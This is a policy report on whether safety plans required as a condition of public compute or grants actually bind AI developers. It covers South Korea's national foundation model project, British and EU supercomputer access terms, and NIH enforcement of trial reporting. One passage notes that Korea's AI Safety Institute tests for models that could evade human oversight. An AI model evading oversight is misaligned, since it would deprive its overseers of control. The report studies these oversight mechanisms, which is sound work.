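# AI safety plans required as a condition of public money: when they bind and when they stay on paper

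## What a mandated safety plan is and how funding is meant to enforce it

A mandated safety plan is a government-required document in which an organisation sets out the risks of its activity and what it will do about them. Food processors and chemical plants have written such plans for decades. AI developers are newer to them, and often have to write them when they want something from the state, such as computing time, a grant or a contract.

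Suppose a company wants to train a large language model but lacks the hardware. A ministry offers it a year's use of publicly owned processors on condition that it first submits a safety plan. The plan must cover which dangerous abilities the model might acquire, how staff will test for them, and who can stop a release. The company writes forty pages, an official puts them on file, and training begins. The company's engineers may now run tests they would otherwise have skipped, or they may never open the plan again.

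Public compute means processors that the state pays for and allots to researchers or companies. A funding condition is a duty that a company accepts in exchange for them. In this report, a plan is binding when departing from it brings a consequence that the recipient expects and wants to avoid. Even without legal force, an informal promise to a ministry can bind a company that needs that ministry's goodwill next year. A plan backed by statute does not bind a company that is confident nobody will check. Paper compliance means producing the plan without changing practice.

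Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) describe conditions on government benefits as a familiar regulatory tool in the United States. They give the example of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, whose conditions helped to desegregate southern hospitals. For AI, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that mechanisms that steer capital, such as procurement, have the advantage of built-in enforcement. A funding condition does enforce the filing of a safety plan, since a company without one gets no processors, but whether it also enforces what the plan says depends on what the funder does once funding begins.

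### Plans, attestations, test results and terms of use

Governments often ask AI developers for something less than a safety plan, and official language tends to blur the difference. An attestation is a recipient's signed statement that it has a plan or meets a requirement. Nobody outside the company checks it, so a ministry that collects one may know nothing about what the company intends to do. A test result is a score, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused on a given day. It is evidence about one version of one model and doesn't show what the company will do if the next version scores worse. A terms-of-use clause forbids certain uses of the processors, such as weapons work, and the company can accept it without analysing anything.

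A plan requires more of the recipient, which has to study its own risks and commit to particular steps that an inspector can compare with what the staff do. The four are often combined. For example, a plan may include a promise to run a test, and an executive may attest that the plan exists. But a vague plan that nobody reads will constrain a company less than a precise clause that the funder enforces.

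### Regulating the planning stage

Academics usually call rules that require plans management-based regulation, a term from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. A rule about acting prescribes a technology or procedure, such as a particular kind of refrigeration in a meat plant. A rule about output sets a required result, such as a ceiling on Salmonella in the finished product. Under a management-based rule, the plant must work out where contamination could enter, decide what to do at each point and write the procedures down. For the company with the public processors, the three approaches would be to prescribe a filter, cap the rate of harmful answers or require a plan.

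Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a regulator should prescribe technology, set required results or require plans depends on the regulator's costs. Prescribing technology works where firms are similar and their methods change slowly. Setting results works where the regulator can measure them at low cost. The theoretical case for requiring plans is strongest where neither condition holds. In one of their examples, fruit juice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two processors use the same ingredients, techniques and premises, even for comparable products. Perishable food may also have to leave the plant before laboratory results are available. Chemical accidents are even harder to regulate by results, because they are rare and no test for safe handling exists.

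In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI's possible harms are too numerous and ill-defined for a regulator to list in advance. Its uses range from cancer screening to film recommendations, and models change as developers retrain them. They make an exception for narrow systems, such as an AI-assisted brake, which regulators can test like any other brake. For other systems, they want firms to document what the system is for and how it might fail, attack their own models to find failures, and revise their procedures as they learn. They concede that such rules don't guarantee good results.

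Regulators leave the analysis to the firm because it knows more than they do, but this also makes the analysis hard for them to check. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has an incentive not to disclose a measure it discovers that would help the public at the firm's expense, and that it gains most by leaving out the hazards an inspector is least likely to spot.

They show with a small calculation that enforcement can make this worse. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving worth $1 million. Without enforcement, it expects to gain $100,000 and will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something useful only to the public, on which the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million, the expected loss of $200,000 outweighs the expected gain and the firm prefers not to plan. A regulator who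 wants firms to carry out their plans therefore also has to monitor how firms make those plans.

### From requirement to sanction

Five steps separate a government's decision to ask for a plan from a change in what a recipient does: requirement, content, review, verification and sanction. A scheme can fail at any of them. Most of Coglianese and Lazer's evidence comes from American food safety, where firms must write plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor identifies the points in production where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and records whether it stays within the limit.

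A safety plan requirement fails if it doesn't oblige the recipient to follow the plan. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans but leaves firms free to ignore them. A funder can make the same mistake less visibly if it awards points for a safety plan when comparing applications but never writes the plan into the funding agreement.

Mandates differ in how precisely they specify what a plan must contain. The Massachusetts rules ask for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives to toxic chemicals, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that a firm's operating instructions must address, from first startup to equipment inspections. Inspectors applying loose criteria cannot call a plan inadequate without seeming arbitrary, but very tight criteria remove the flexibility that justified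 planning. A plan's content is bad if any other company could have filed it or if it omits the awkward hazards. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspects, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete.

At the review step, somebody competent reads the plan and can send it back. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States looks at them later, during inspections. Review fails when plans go unread. The department's two largest inspection offices told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they would need up to five more years to review the plans in their districts. Inspectors were already in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, and lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good.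 Coglianese and Crum discuss a 2018 crash in which a car with autonomous driving technology struck and killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night. They suggest that a competent outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing, though they offer this only as a possibility.

Verification means comparing a firm's practice with its plan. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year and looked at one product line each time. On about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector read the firm's records instead. Verification typically fails in this way, with inspectors comparing one document with another and relying on firms to record their own lapses. Governments can use private auditors to supplement their own resources, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

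The sanction is a loss that the funder or regulator imposes for a breach, such as withheld money, a fine, repayment or exclusion from later contracts. It fails when a finding of breach leads only to a letter.

A scheme with weaknesses at these steps may still do some good. Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP began, while auditors were finding the plans incomplete and the inspectors underqualified. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

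### The recipient's arithmetic

A recipient that cares only about its own costs and benefits will carry out its plan if

C < p × q × L + B

where C is the cost of doing so, p the chance of a check that finds a breach, q the chance that a breach, once found, brings punishment, L the loss that the punishment causes, and B the benefit that the recipient itself gets from carrying out the plan. The condition is a compact version of a model in Coglianese and Lazer. In theirs a firm decides twice: first whether to plan and then, knowing what the plan would cost, whether to act on it. Each decision has its own expected penalty. The formula describes the second decision and splits its penalty into p, q and L. All of these are the recipient's own estimates, which may differ from the true values.

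In an invented example, a grant is worth 10 million, carrying out the safety plan costs 500,000, and the recipient gains nothing from doing so. The funder rarely inspects (p = 2%) and rarely punishes (q = 5%). If the punishment is loss of the whole grant, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × 10 million, or 10,000, which is a fiftieth of the cost of compliance. If p is 90% and q is 50%, the expected loss rises to 4.5 million, and carrying out the plan is much cheaper than ignoring it.

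Raising only one of the two probabilities is not enough in this example. If inspection is thorough (90%) but punishment remains unlikely (5%), the expected loss is 450,000, which is still less than the cost. If punishment is certain (100%) but the inspection rate stays at 2%, the expected loss is 200,000.

The arithmetic also shows why a badly designed funding condition naturally leads to paper compliance, in which sensible recipients always file a plan but seldom follow it. A recipient that doesn't file a plan is almost certain to lose the entire grant, because an official will notice the empty field in the application. Writing the plan costs very little by comparison. If the recipient then fails to follow it, the penalty may be the 10,000 from the first case.

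The formula does not show that L and C can change. L shrinks as the recipient spends the money, and a recipient cannot return processor hours it has used. When 1 million of the 10 million is left to pay and the funder cannot realistically recover the rest, even the strict funder's threat comes to 450,000, less than the cost of compliance. The prospect of further grants can keep L high to the end, so a funder has more leverage over a company that expects to apply again. C depends partly on the recipient, because the recipient writes the plan. A company that expects strict enforcement can lower its cost of compliance by promising less. The main defence against this is to review the plan's content.

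### Why funders hesitate to punish

Funders find q the hardest term in the formula to raise. A regulator loses nothing by fining a factory, but a ministry that takes back its processors halts a model it wanted, wastes what it has already spent, and has to explain why it chose that company.

Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, examined why US federal agencies rarely cut off grants to states and cities that break the conditions. The usual explanations are that a cut-off hurts the people the grant was meant to help, that offices set up to give money away have little will or capacity to take it back, and that politicians intervene. Another is respect for states' autonomy, which has no bearing on companies. She thinks these explanations are overdrawn and notes that scholars have offered little empirical evidence for them. An agency can withhold part of a grant,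 or withhold it temporarily, until the recipient complies. The threat of a cut-off is also meant to make actual cut-offs unnecessary, but it works only if recipients believe it. If they know the agency will never carry it out, they have reason to do no more than the minimum. Historians of American schooling credit the threat of lost funds, and some actual cut-offs, with playing a significant part in desegregating southern schools in the late 1960s.

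Her argument for partial withholding fits the illustrative case, where the smaller penalty is the stronger incentive because the funder is more willing to impose it. If the funder inspects well (p of 90%) but would cancel the whole grant only 5% of the time, the grantee's expected loss is 450,000. If the funder would instead withhold a tenth of the grant 90% of the time, the expected loss is 810,000.

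Something close to this happened at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. Researchers there have a simpler duty than a safety plan, which is to post the results of clinical trials on a public register. The register shows which results are missing, so breaches are easy to detect. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. It found that 35 had reported on time, 12 had reported late and 25 had not reported at all. The auditors blamed weak procedures, limited enforcement and NIH's habit of continuing to fund the people responsible. TranspariMED, a campaign group that published extracts from the audit, drew attention to the finding that 21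 of the 37 parties in breach had begun a new NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. The law also allowed a heavier penalty. The FDA could fine offenders up to $10,000 a day (a large L), but according to UAEM (2024), another campaign group, it had never done so (a q of zero).

NIH then tightened its procedures by adding automated checks for missing results from October 2021, according to GAO. It notified late grantees, who had 60 days to respond before it could suspend their funding. NIH officials told GAO, in a passage that TranspariMED reproduced, that the procedure had brought 235 delinquent grantees into compliance by November 2022 and that the agency had never suspended a grant for failing to report results. Researchers outside NIH's own laboratories also had to prove that they had reported their results before they could file the annual progress report required for the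 next year's funding. Harvard Catalyst's *NIH toughens enforcement of delayed clinical trials reporting* gives a later NIH count of 530 trials run outside its laboratories, with results due in 2020 to 2022, of which 96% had reported.

The comparable share in the earlier audit was 47 of 72, or about 65%, though the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. The later one is NIH's own, leaves out its in-house trials, and does not separate late reports from punctual ones. Still, the change is large and in the direction that Pasachoff's argument predicts. It is a limited precedent for safety plans because of C. Posting results that a researcher already has takes little effort, so a modest threat is enough, whereas a safety plan may require a company to delay a product. NIH also was not as firm in everything it oversees. CIDRAP's *NIH must better track unused research funds* reports a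 later GAO finding that NIH did not consistently act when grantees' financial and progress reports came in late.

Funders can also cut off money on a large scale when politics favours it. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,800 NIH grants under an executive order against diversity programmes, and GAO concluded that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, according to Axios' *Trump admin improperly withheld NIH funds* (2025). The episode shows that a government can be willing to stop paying, but it does little to strengthen safety conditions, because the threat of losing a grant gives a recipient a reason to comply only if compliance protects the money. If a change of policy may end the grant anyway, following the safety plan offers less protection.

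### When planning pays for itself

This section has so far treated B as small, but many advocates of planning rules think it is often large, because firms do not know their own risks until someone makes them look. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a search for improvements costs money and may turn up nothing, so a firm may rationally decline to search even where worthwhile improvements exist. Once a rule has forced the firm to spend that money, it will adopt any improvements that benefit it without further pressure, so a government has to enforce only the planning. Massachusetts based its toxic chemicals law on this theory, and many firms there carried out plans that they had no duty to follow.

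If B exceeds C, the formula holds even when p and q are zero, and the argument about inspection and punishment is unnecessary. In the illustrative case with the lax funder, a benefit of a little over 490,000 would be enough. Enforcement would also cost less, because a firm that expects to gain from its plan has less reason to hide what it finds.

Coglianese and Lazer think that, most often, the firm probably lacks sufficient reason either to plan or to act on the plan. Its incentive to act depends largely on who would be harmed. If the company with the public processors discovers through planning that its model leaks customers' data, it will want to fix the fault for its own sake. It has less reason to fix a model that gives useful help to someone making a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on strangers and the fix might delay the company by months.

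## South Korea: state-funded processors for national AI models

South Korea's government runs a programme similar to the one imagined in the previous section. Since 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT has supplied processors to companies that train large AI models. Roughly every six months, it reviews their work and drops some companies from the programme. The ministry wants the programme, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, to produce general-purpose models that do not depend on American or Chinese developers.

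The ministry opened applications in June 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, the ministry wanted models that reached at least 95% of the performance of leading models from the preceding six months. It offered each team 500 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI), rising to more than 1,000 for teams that passed the reviews. It budgeted 157.6 billion won to lease the GPUs until mid-2026. It also offered training data and up to 2 billion won a year towards the cost of researchers a team recruited from abroad.

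In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* put their combined support at around 200 billion won, or $136 million. The Asia Business Daily reported that all five teams received data, but only Upstage asked for help with recruitment. Upstage, NC AI and LG each received either 512 Nvidia B200 processors or 1,024 older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud initially received none because they had won the contract to lease processors to the project, but they would become eligible in the second half of 2026.

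The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first review, but in January 2026 it dropped two. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold, according to Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*, and Naver Cloud failed the requirement that models be independently built. The ministry reopened applications, and Motif Technologies, a small company that had lost in 2025, filled the vacancy. The ministry dropped Motif in August 2026. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) gives the final scores out of 100 as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. The three remaining teams were each to have about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, at a cost of 40 billion won per team.

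The next elimination is likely in early 2027 and should leave two teams, according to Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). The ministry may change the format after that. According to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council and a former Naver Cloud executive, has called for a review of whether the project still serves its purpose.

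### What the teams had to promise on safety

Press accounts of the project's call, selection and two reviews mention neither a required safety plan nor a duty to cooperate with the country's AI Safety Institute. The teams' agreements with the ministry may contain safety clauses that journalists did not report.

The ministry did require applicants to submit a written plan for contributing to the nation, for instance by widening public access to AI. It judged this plan as part of expected impact, one of four selection criteria, none of which mentioned safety. The other three were technical capability and experience, the quality of the objectives, and the quality of the strategy and technology.

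The project assessed safety through a benchmark. In both reviews the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for users' ratings. Safety was one of several topics in the benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. That benchmark counted for 10 points in January and 15 in August. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists the seven areas of the August version as mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The ministry published no separate weight for safety, but if the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100 in August.

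The other 25 benchmark points in August came from an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, lists the index's nine tests, which cover areas including coding, scientific reasoning and office work. None is a safety test, although one measures how often a model invents facts. The first set of Korean test materials that the government commissioned for the project in 2025 did not cover safety either. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Models to Undergo Korean Evaluation* (2025) describes three datasets, at 800 million won each, for mathematics, knowledge of Korea and long documents.

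If the weights were equal, any of the three surviving teams could have scored zero for safety in August and still advanced. LG, the lowest of them, would have fallen from 69.0 to 66.9 at worst, still above Motif's 65.8. The actual differences were smaller. The four teams averaged 13.05 on the NIA benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so the worst cannot have been much more than 1.5 points behind the best on all seven areas together. Motif missed third place by 3.2 points. According to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung attributed its elimination to relatively low marks for usability and applicability.

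The expert panel may have looked at safety more closely. Seoul Shinmun reported that the panel credited LG for how it managed its model's risks. But only 2.4 points separated the panel's highest and lowest scores, so this credit could not by itself have kept LG in the competition or eliminated Motif. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* also describes LG's model as strong on reliability and safety, citing its ninth place worldwide for avoiding invented facts. But a model that seldom invents facts could still give accurate help to someone building a weapon.

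In the argument that followed the August result, Motif, which had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, demanded to see the detailed marks. For *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, 서 (2026) consulted academics and industry figures about the next review. They wanted more varied benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and a future for the losing teams. One included security among the qualities a Korean model needs, but none proposed a safety plan.

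### How the ministry enforced independence

By contrast, the ministry treated independence as a minimum standard, so a team that failed it could not make up for it with good marks elsewhere.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that, to meet the standard, a team had to train its model from scratch with its own architecture, data and training process, although it could use open-source tools. No outside licence could limit control of the model, and the team had to disclose what it had borrowed and comply with open-source licences. The ten outside experts read each team's technical reports and its training logs, which record how a model's errors shrink during training. The logs help show whether a team started from scratch. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, the settings that it learns in training, so its early errors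 are far larger than those of a model that starts with somebody else's trained weights.

Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders, which turn video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. The licences were not a problem, but the ministry objected that Naver Cloud had kept the trained weights instead of resetting them and retraining the encoders on its own data. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), Naver Cloud's total score was among the top four, and the ministry had intended to keep four teams. The independence standard therefore decided the outcome.

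Naver Cloud lost its place and the prospect of free processors. If it had stayed in and passed the August review, its share for the second half of 2026 would have been worth about 40 billion won, or roughly $27 million at the exchange rate used above. It accepted the decision and said it would not reapply, though the ministry would have allowed it to. Naver Cloud could still bid for other state programmes. In August 2026 it and LG were bidding together for a ministry project to build a model specialised in security, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026).

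The ministry imposed this penalty under a standard that many in the industry found unclear. In The Asia Business Daily's *[The National AI Team Trapped by the Independence Dilemma] "Reference Allowed*, an unnamed industry representative said that all five original teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures, some with few changes. A computer scientist at Seoul National University thought it unreasonable to put so much weight on independence when the whole field learns from open models. Nearly two weeks after the eliminations, an official explained that companies could use open models but had to prove that they could design and train a model themselves, with evidence such as logs of the model's errors. Naver Cloud could fairly have complained that this guidance came late.

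Most of the usual reasons for a funder not to punish a team were weak here. The ministry had four other teams, had announced from the start that it would drop some, and could find a replacement within weeks. Officials also had their own reason to act, because a borrowed model would have defeated the purpose of the project. The ministry could use the competition to enforce a safety condition just as easily, but it has less reason of its own to want one because its main aim is to catch up with foreign developers.

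There is some evidence that enforcing the condition influenced applicants. When the ministry reopened the competition, Motif and another company, Trillion Labs, stressed that they had developed their own architectures. According to OhmyNews, Motif also wrote its own tokeniser, which splits text into units for the model, and its own optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. But Motif had applied in 2025, before anyone was disqualified, and may already have worked this way. The condition may have attracted companies that already met it rather than changed how they worked.

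### The AI Safety Institute tests models after release

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a public body that opened in November 2024, could examine the funded models. Its *AI Safety Assessment* describes the institute's work as identifying risks that need national attention, such as models that could help someone produce chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight, and developing methods, datasets and tools to test for them. The document mentions no power to approve or stop a release.

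The ministry published the first of these evaluations, of Kakao's model Kanana Essence 1.5, in December 2025. Kakao had applied to the national project and lost. Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both were 2024 models, so the result is little evidence of how Kanana compared with its contemporaries.

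By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none before release. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* reported the figure and contrasted it with the United States and Britain, where government testers had examined some models before release. The ministry replied that governments rarely evaluate a commercial model and publish the results. It said Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France and Australia had never done so.

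This may be a fair defence of the institute's openness, but it does not address the timing of the tests. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce testing before release, and South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for giving the institute an unreleased model. Timing matters especially for this project because the ministry favoured teams that promised to let other companies use their models freely. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the model would remain available even if the institute found a dangerous ability a month later.

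The ministry could presumably secure the early access that the institute lacks without a new law, by making it a condition of the next round of support. It already obtains training logs from the teams. It also revises the project's goals and criteria every six months, in consultation with the teams, so it could add the condition soon.

In its *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy told the ministry in February 2026 to build, by the end of the year, a standing system for checking home-built AI models. The instruction is among measures against cyberattacks, so the checks may cover whether outsiders can attack a model rather than what the model can help its users do. The Council also asked agencies to work out advantages in public tenders for companies that have a policy for finding, reporting and disclosing security flaws. That would modestly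 reward a safety practice with public money, but it is separate from the grants of processors.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

Companies in the project must also obey the AI Basic Act, a general law that took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that the law sets duties for two overlapping groups of systems. "High-performance" systems must have the safety measures in Article 32. "High-impact" systems, which officials identify by how widely people use them and how severely they could affect fundamental rights, fall under Articles 33 to 35. A business that uses a high-impact system must post on its website its plan for reducing risks, its measures to protect users, and the contact details of whoever supervises the system. This requirement comes close to a mandated safety plan, and it applies because of what the system does, whether or not the state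 has paid for it.

A system counts as high-performance above a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This probably means the total used in training, which is what AI laws usually count, although Lee gives the threshold in operations per second, a speed no existing computer comes near. If it is a training total, the state's processors alone are unlikely to be enough to exceed it. Over six months, or about 16 million seconds, each of 1,000 processors would have to sustain more than 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is above a B200's rated speed in the number formats developers normally use for training. A team would have to add a good deal of its own hardware to pass the threshold, and a team that stays below it has no duties under Article 32.

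The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Lee, only four kinds of breach could lead to a fine, among them a foreign company's failure to register a domestic agent. The government has promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027, a year after the Act took effect. Even after that, fines will give the teams little incentive to comply, however strict the inspectors are, because the processors that each surviving team receives for half a year cost more than 1,300 times the largest fine.

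The government has reasons for going slowly. It introduced the grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply. The definition of a high-impact system was still unclear when the law took effect, and it would be hard to justify fining a company for misreading it. The European Union gave companies longer to prepare and has still delayed parts of its own AI law. Officials also worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. Ha cited a June 2026 US export control on a model from Anthropic, an American developer, as a sign that South Korea could lose access to the best systems. Korean models are also still behind. The best of them scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, 16 points below the leader, so they are less likely to add dangerous abilities that people cannot already find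 elsewhere.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the law. Businesses, particularly small ones without legal staff, object to the paperwork. Civil society groups think the Act protects users too little, because it concentrates on assessments and documents and gives little weight to whether the resulting systems are safe. The national human rights commission has warned that vague wording will leave loopholes. Lee wants the government to define high-impact systems by use, phase in enforcement and raise the fines, since the present maximum is too low to matter much to a medium-sized or large company.

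The case for delay is reasonable for a law that covers every AI business in the country. It is a much weaker reason not to require a safety plan in the national project. That requirement would have applied to a handful of teams, several led by large companies, which had chosen to seek public support and were already undergoing expert review.

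## Public supercomputers and research grants: what applicants must promise

Britain and the European Union also give researchers and companies time on publicly owned supercomputers. Their published calls for applications don't require a safety plan. The larger British calls come closest, because applicants must explain how they will manage the ethical issues in their project. In the United States, federal agencies seldom attach conditions about AI to their research and other grants.

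### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is Britain's national pool of computing for AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs it with the science ministry. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. AIRR allocates time in GPU hours (one hour's use of one processor), and its requirements depend on how many hours an applicant requests.

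The Gateway route gives beginners and teams testing their code up to 10,000 GPU hours, which they must use within three months. According to UKRI (2025), a member of staff gives each application a light-touch review. The criteria, which do not include ethics, are whether the project is in scope, whether the computing would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information.

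The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered bigger projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours each, from a total of 8 million. One of its four criteria was "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations, including how to manage these considerations". A call in late 2025 had a similar criterion, but without the words about managing them. The addition is a step towards a plan, since applicants must now propose measures as well as list issues. The requirement is still loose, because a team training a model on hospital scans could write about patients' privacy and never consider what else someone might do with the model.

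Other applicants read these answers. Each scores up to five proposals, and anyone who misses the deadline forfeits their own application. UKRI uses separate pools of reviewers so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking others down. This method takes few resources for a large call, but a fusion physicist may have no experience of assessing AI risks. The 2025 call used an appointed panel of AI researchers, scientists and computing experts. In 2026 officials sorted the scored proposals into three tiers and allocated some of the hours by lot. The published guidance sets no separate minimum score for ethics, so a strong proposal could probably succeed despite a weak answer, much as a Korean team could have succeeded despite a poor safety score.

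Startups can apply instead to Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that invests in British AI companies and offers each up to 1 million GPU hours. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: relevance to national capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing. Recipients undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. The four criteria do not include safety or ethics, and neither did the three for the unit's pilot call in mid-2025, although that call was for people doing frontier AI research.

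Six startups received computing time through the unit in April 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes one condition, a right of first refusal for Sovereign AI on future investments in some of the startups. The contracts may contain safety terms that the announcement left out, but the condition ministers chose to publicise protects the state's financial interest. The Korean ministry similarly enforced the independence rule that served its own purpose.

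This way of allocating scrutiny is hard to defend. A materials scientist who wants 50,000 hours must discuss ethics in a scored answer, while a startup that wants twenty times as much to train a new general-purpose model doesn't have to, at least under the published criteria. The unit is interested in safety as a product. It lists trust and assurance among the fields it supports, and its procurement scheme will pay companies to develop ways of managing the risks of AI agents.

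A smaller scheme, the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in credits with commercial cloud providers. Assessors considered whether the team could deliver its project "safely" as part of a wider criterion on project readiness, but the call did not define "safely".

### What the operator of Isambard-AI can check and punish

Anyone who uses Isambard-AI enters into a contract with the University of Bristol. The university's *Access Terms* require users to comply, where relevant, with the EU's AI Act, any British laws on AI, and official guidance under those laws. Users already have these duties, but under this clause they could also lose access to the supercomputer for breaching them. The clause does little where no law applies, and Britain has no general AI statute.

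Users must also keep to the project description they gave when applying, which could matter more for safety than the clause about AI laws. The terms leave it unclear whether that description includes the applicant's answer on ethics or covers only the scientific aims. If it includes the answer, the university could treat a broken promise as a breach of contract. Otherwise, the answer counts only towards the applicant's score during selection.

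The university can ask users for information about their software, data and results to check that they are complying, and users must help it answer requests from UKRI or the authorities. But the terms set no timetable for these checks, so whether they happen depends on somebody having a reason to ask.

The university can also suspend access if it or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, and end access for a material breach or for use that poses a security risk to the system or a third party. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, users should expect suspension while the centre investigates serious or repeated breaches. The policy's examples of misuse are mostly ordinary for a shared computer, such as spam, unlicensed software and cryptocurrency mining. The published rules do not show whether the university has ever withdrawn access because someone's model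 posed a danger.

Withdrawing access would be easy in practice. The operator can halt a running program, and the government already reserves the right to pause projects in the open access call when it needs the machine for urgent national work. As with any grant, though, the threat of withdrawal weakens as the user's allocation runs out.

The grant that paid for the computer has a stronger ethics clause. Under the parts of the agreement reproduced in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, the university and its funder are jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues and obtaining any necessary approval before the work begins. The funder can also ask for progress updates and visit. But these terms cover installing the machine, running it and managing access to it. The agreement expressly excludes users' research, and a dangerous model would come from that research.

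The centre does require advance approval for one kind of dangerous research. Anyone who wants to work with material that could radicalise people must first get written permission from a research ethics committee, then notify the university's security staff and the centre's director. The university could use the same procedure for models trained on other dangerous material, such as data about dangerous pathogens. This would affect few users, and the people deciding would have time to consider each request.

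### The EuroHPC AI Factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the European body that provides shared supercomputers. Its AI Factories are centres that combine these machines with technical help for people building AI. Slides by EuroHPC JU (2025) describe three routes for companies, which from smallest to largest are Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. A special group selects the Large Scale projects. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, another EU funder, skip further evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

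Scientists and participants in EU research projects apply separately. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has a stated focus on "ethical" AI, but reviewers judge proposals on excellence; innovation and impact; and quality of implementation, so addressing ethics gives applicants no obvious advantage. Under EuroHPC JU's general guidance, AI Factory users commit to acknowledging the computer in publications, helping with events that publicise results, and filing a final report. Each call's detailed terms of reference may add other commitments.

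EuroHPC JU's earlier *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) explains more fully how EuroHPC checks and enforces such commitments. The centres that host the computers assessed whether each project was technically feasible, and two independent experts scored it from 0 to 5 on each of the same three criteria. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and 10 in total. EuroHPC could easily have added safety as a fourth criterion, and the minimum of 3 would then have stopped applicants from offsetting a bad safety answer with good science.

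Winners of computing time under the 2024 call promised not to use their results for military purposes. They also had to file a final report, within three months of finishing, on their results and their experience of the computer. The call details set a penalty only for failing to report, in which case EuroHPC could reject future proposals from any member of the research group. That threat is serious for scientists who depend on public machines and easy for EuroHPC to carry out, but it only enforces the filing of a report after the computing is over.

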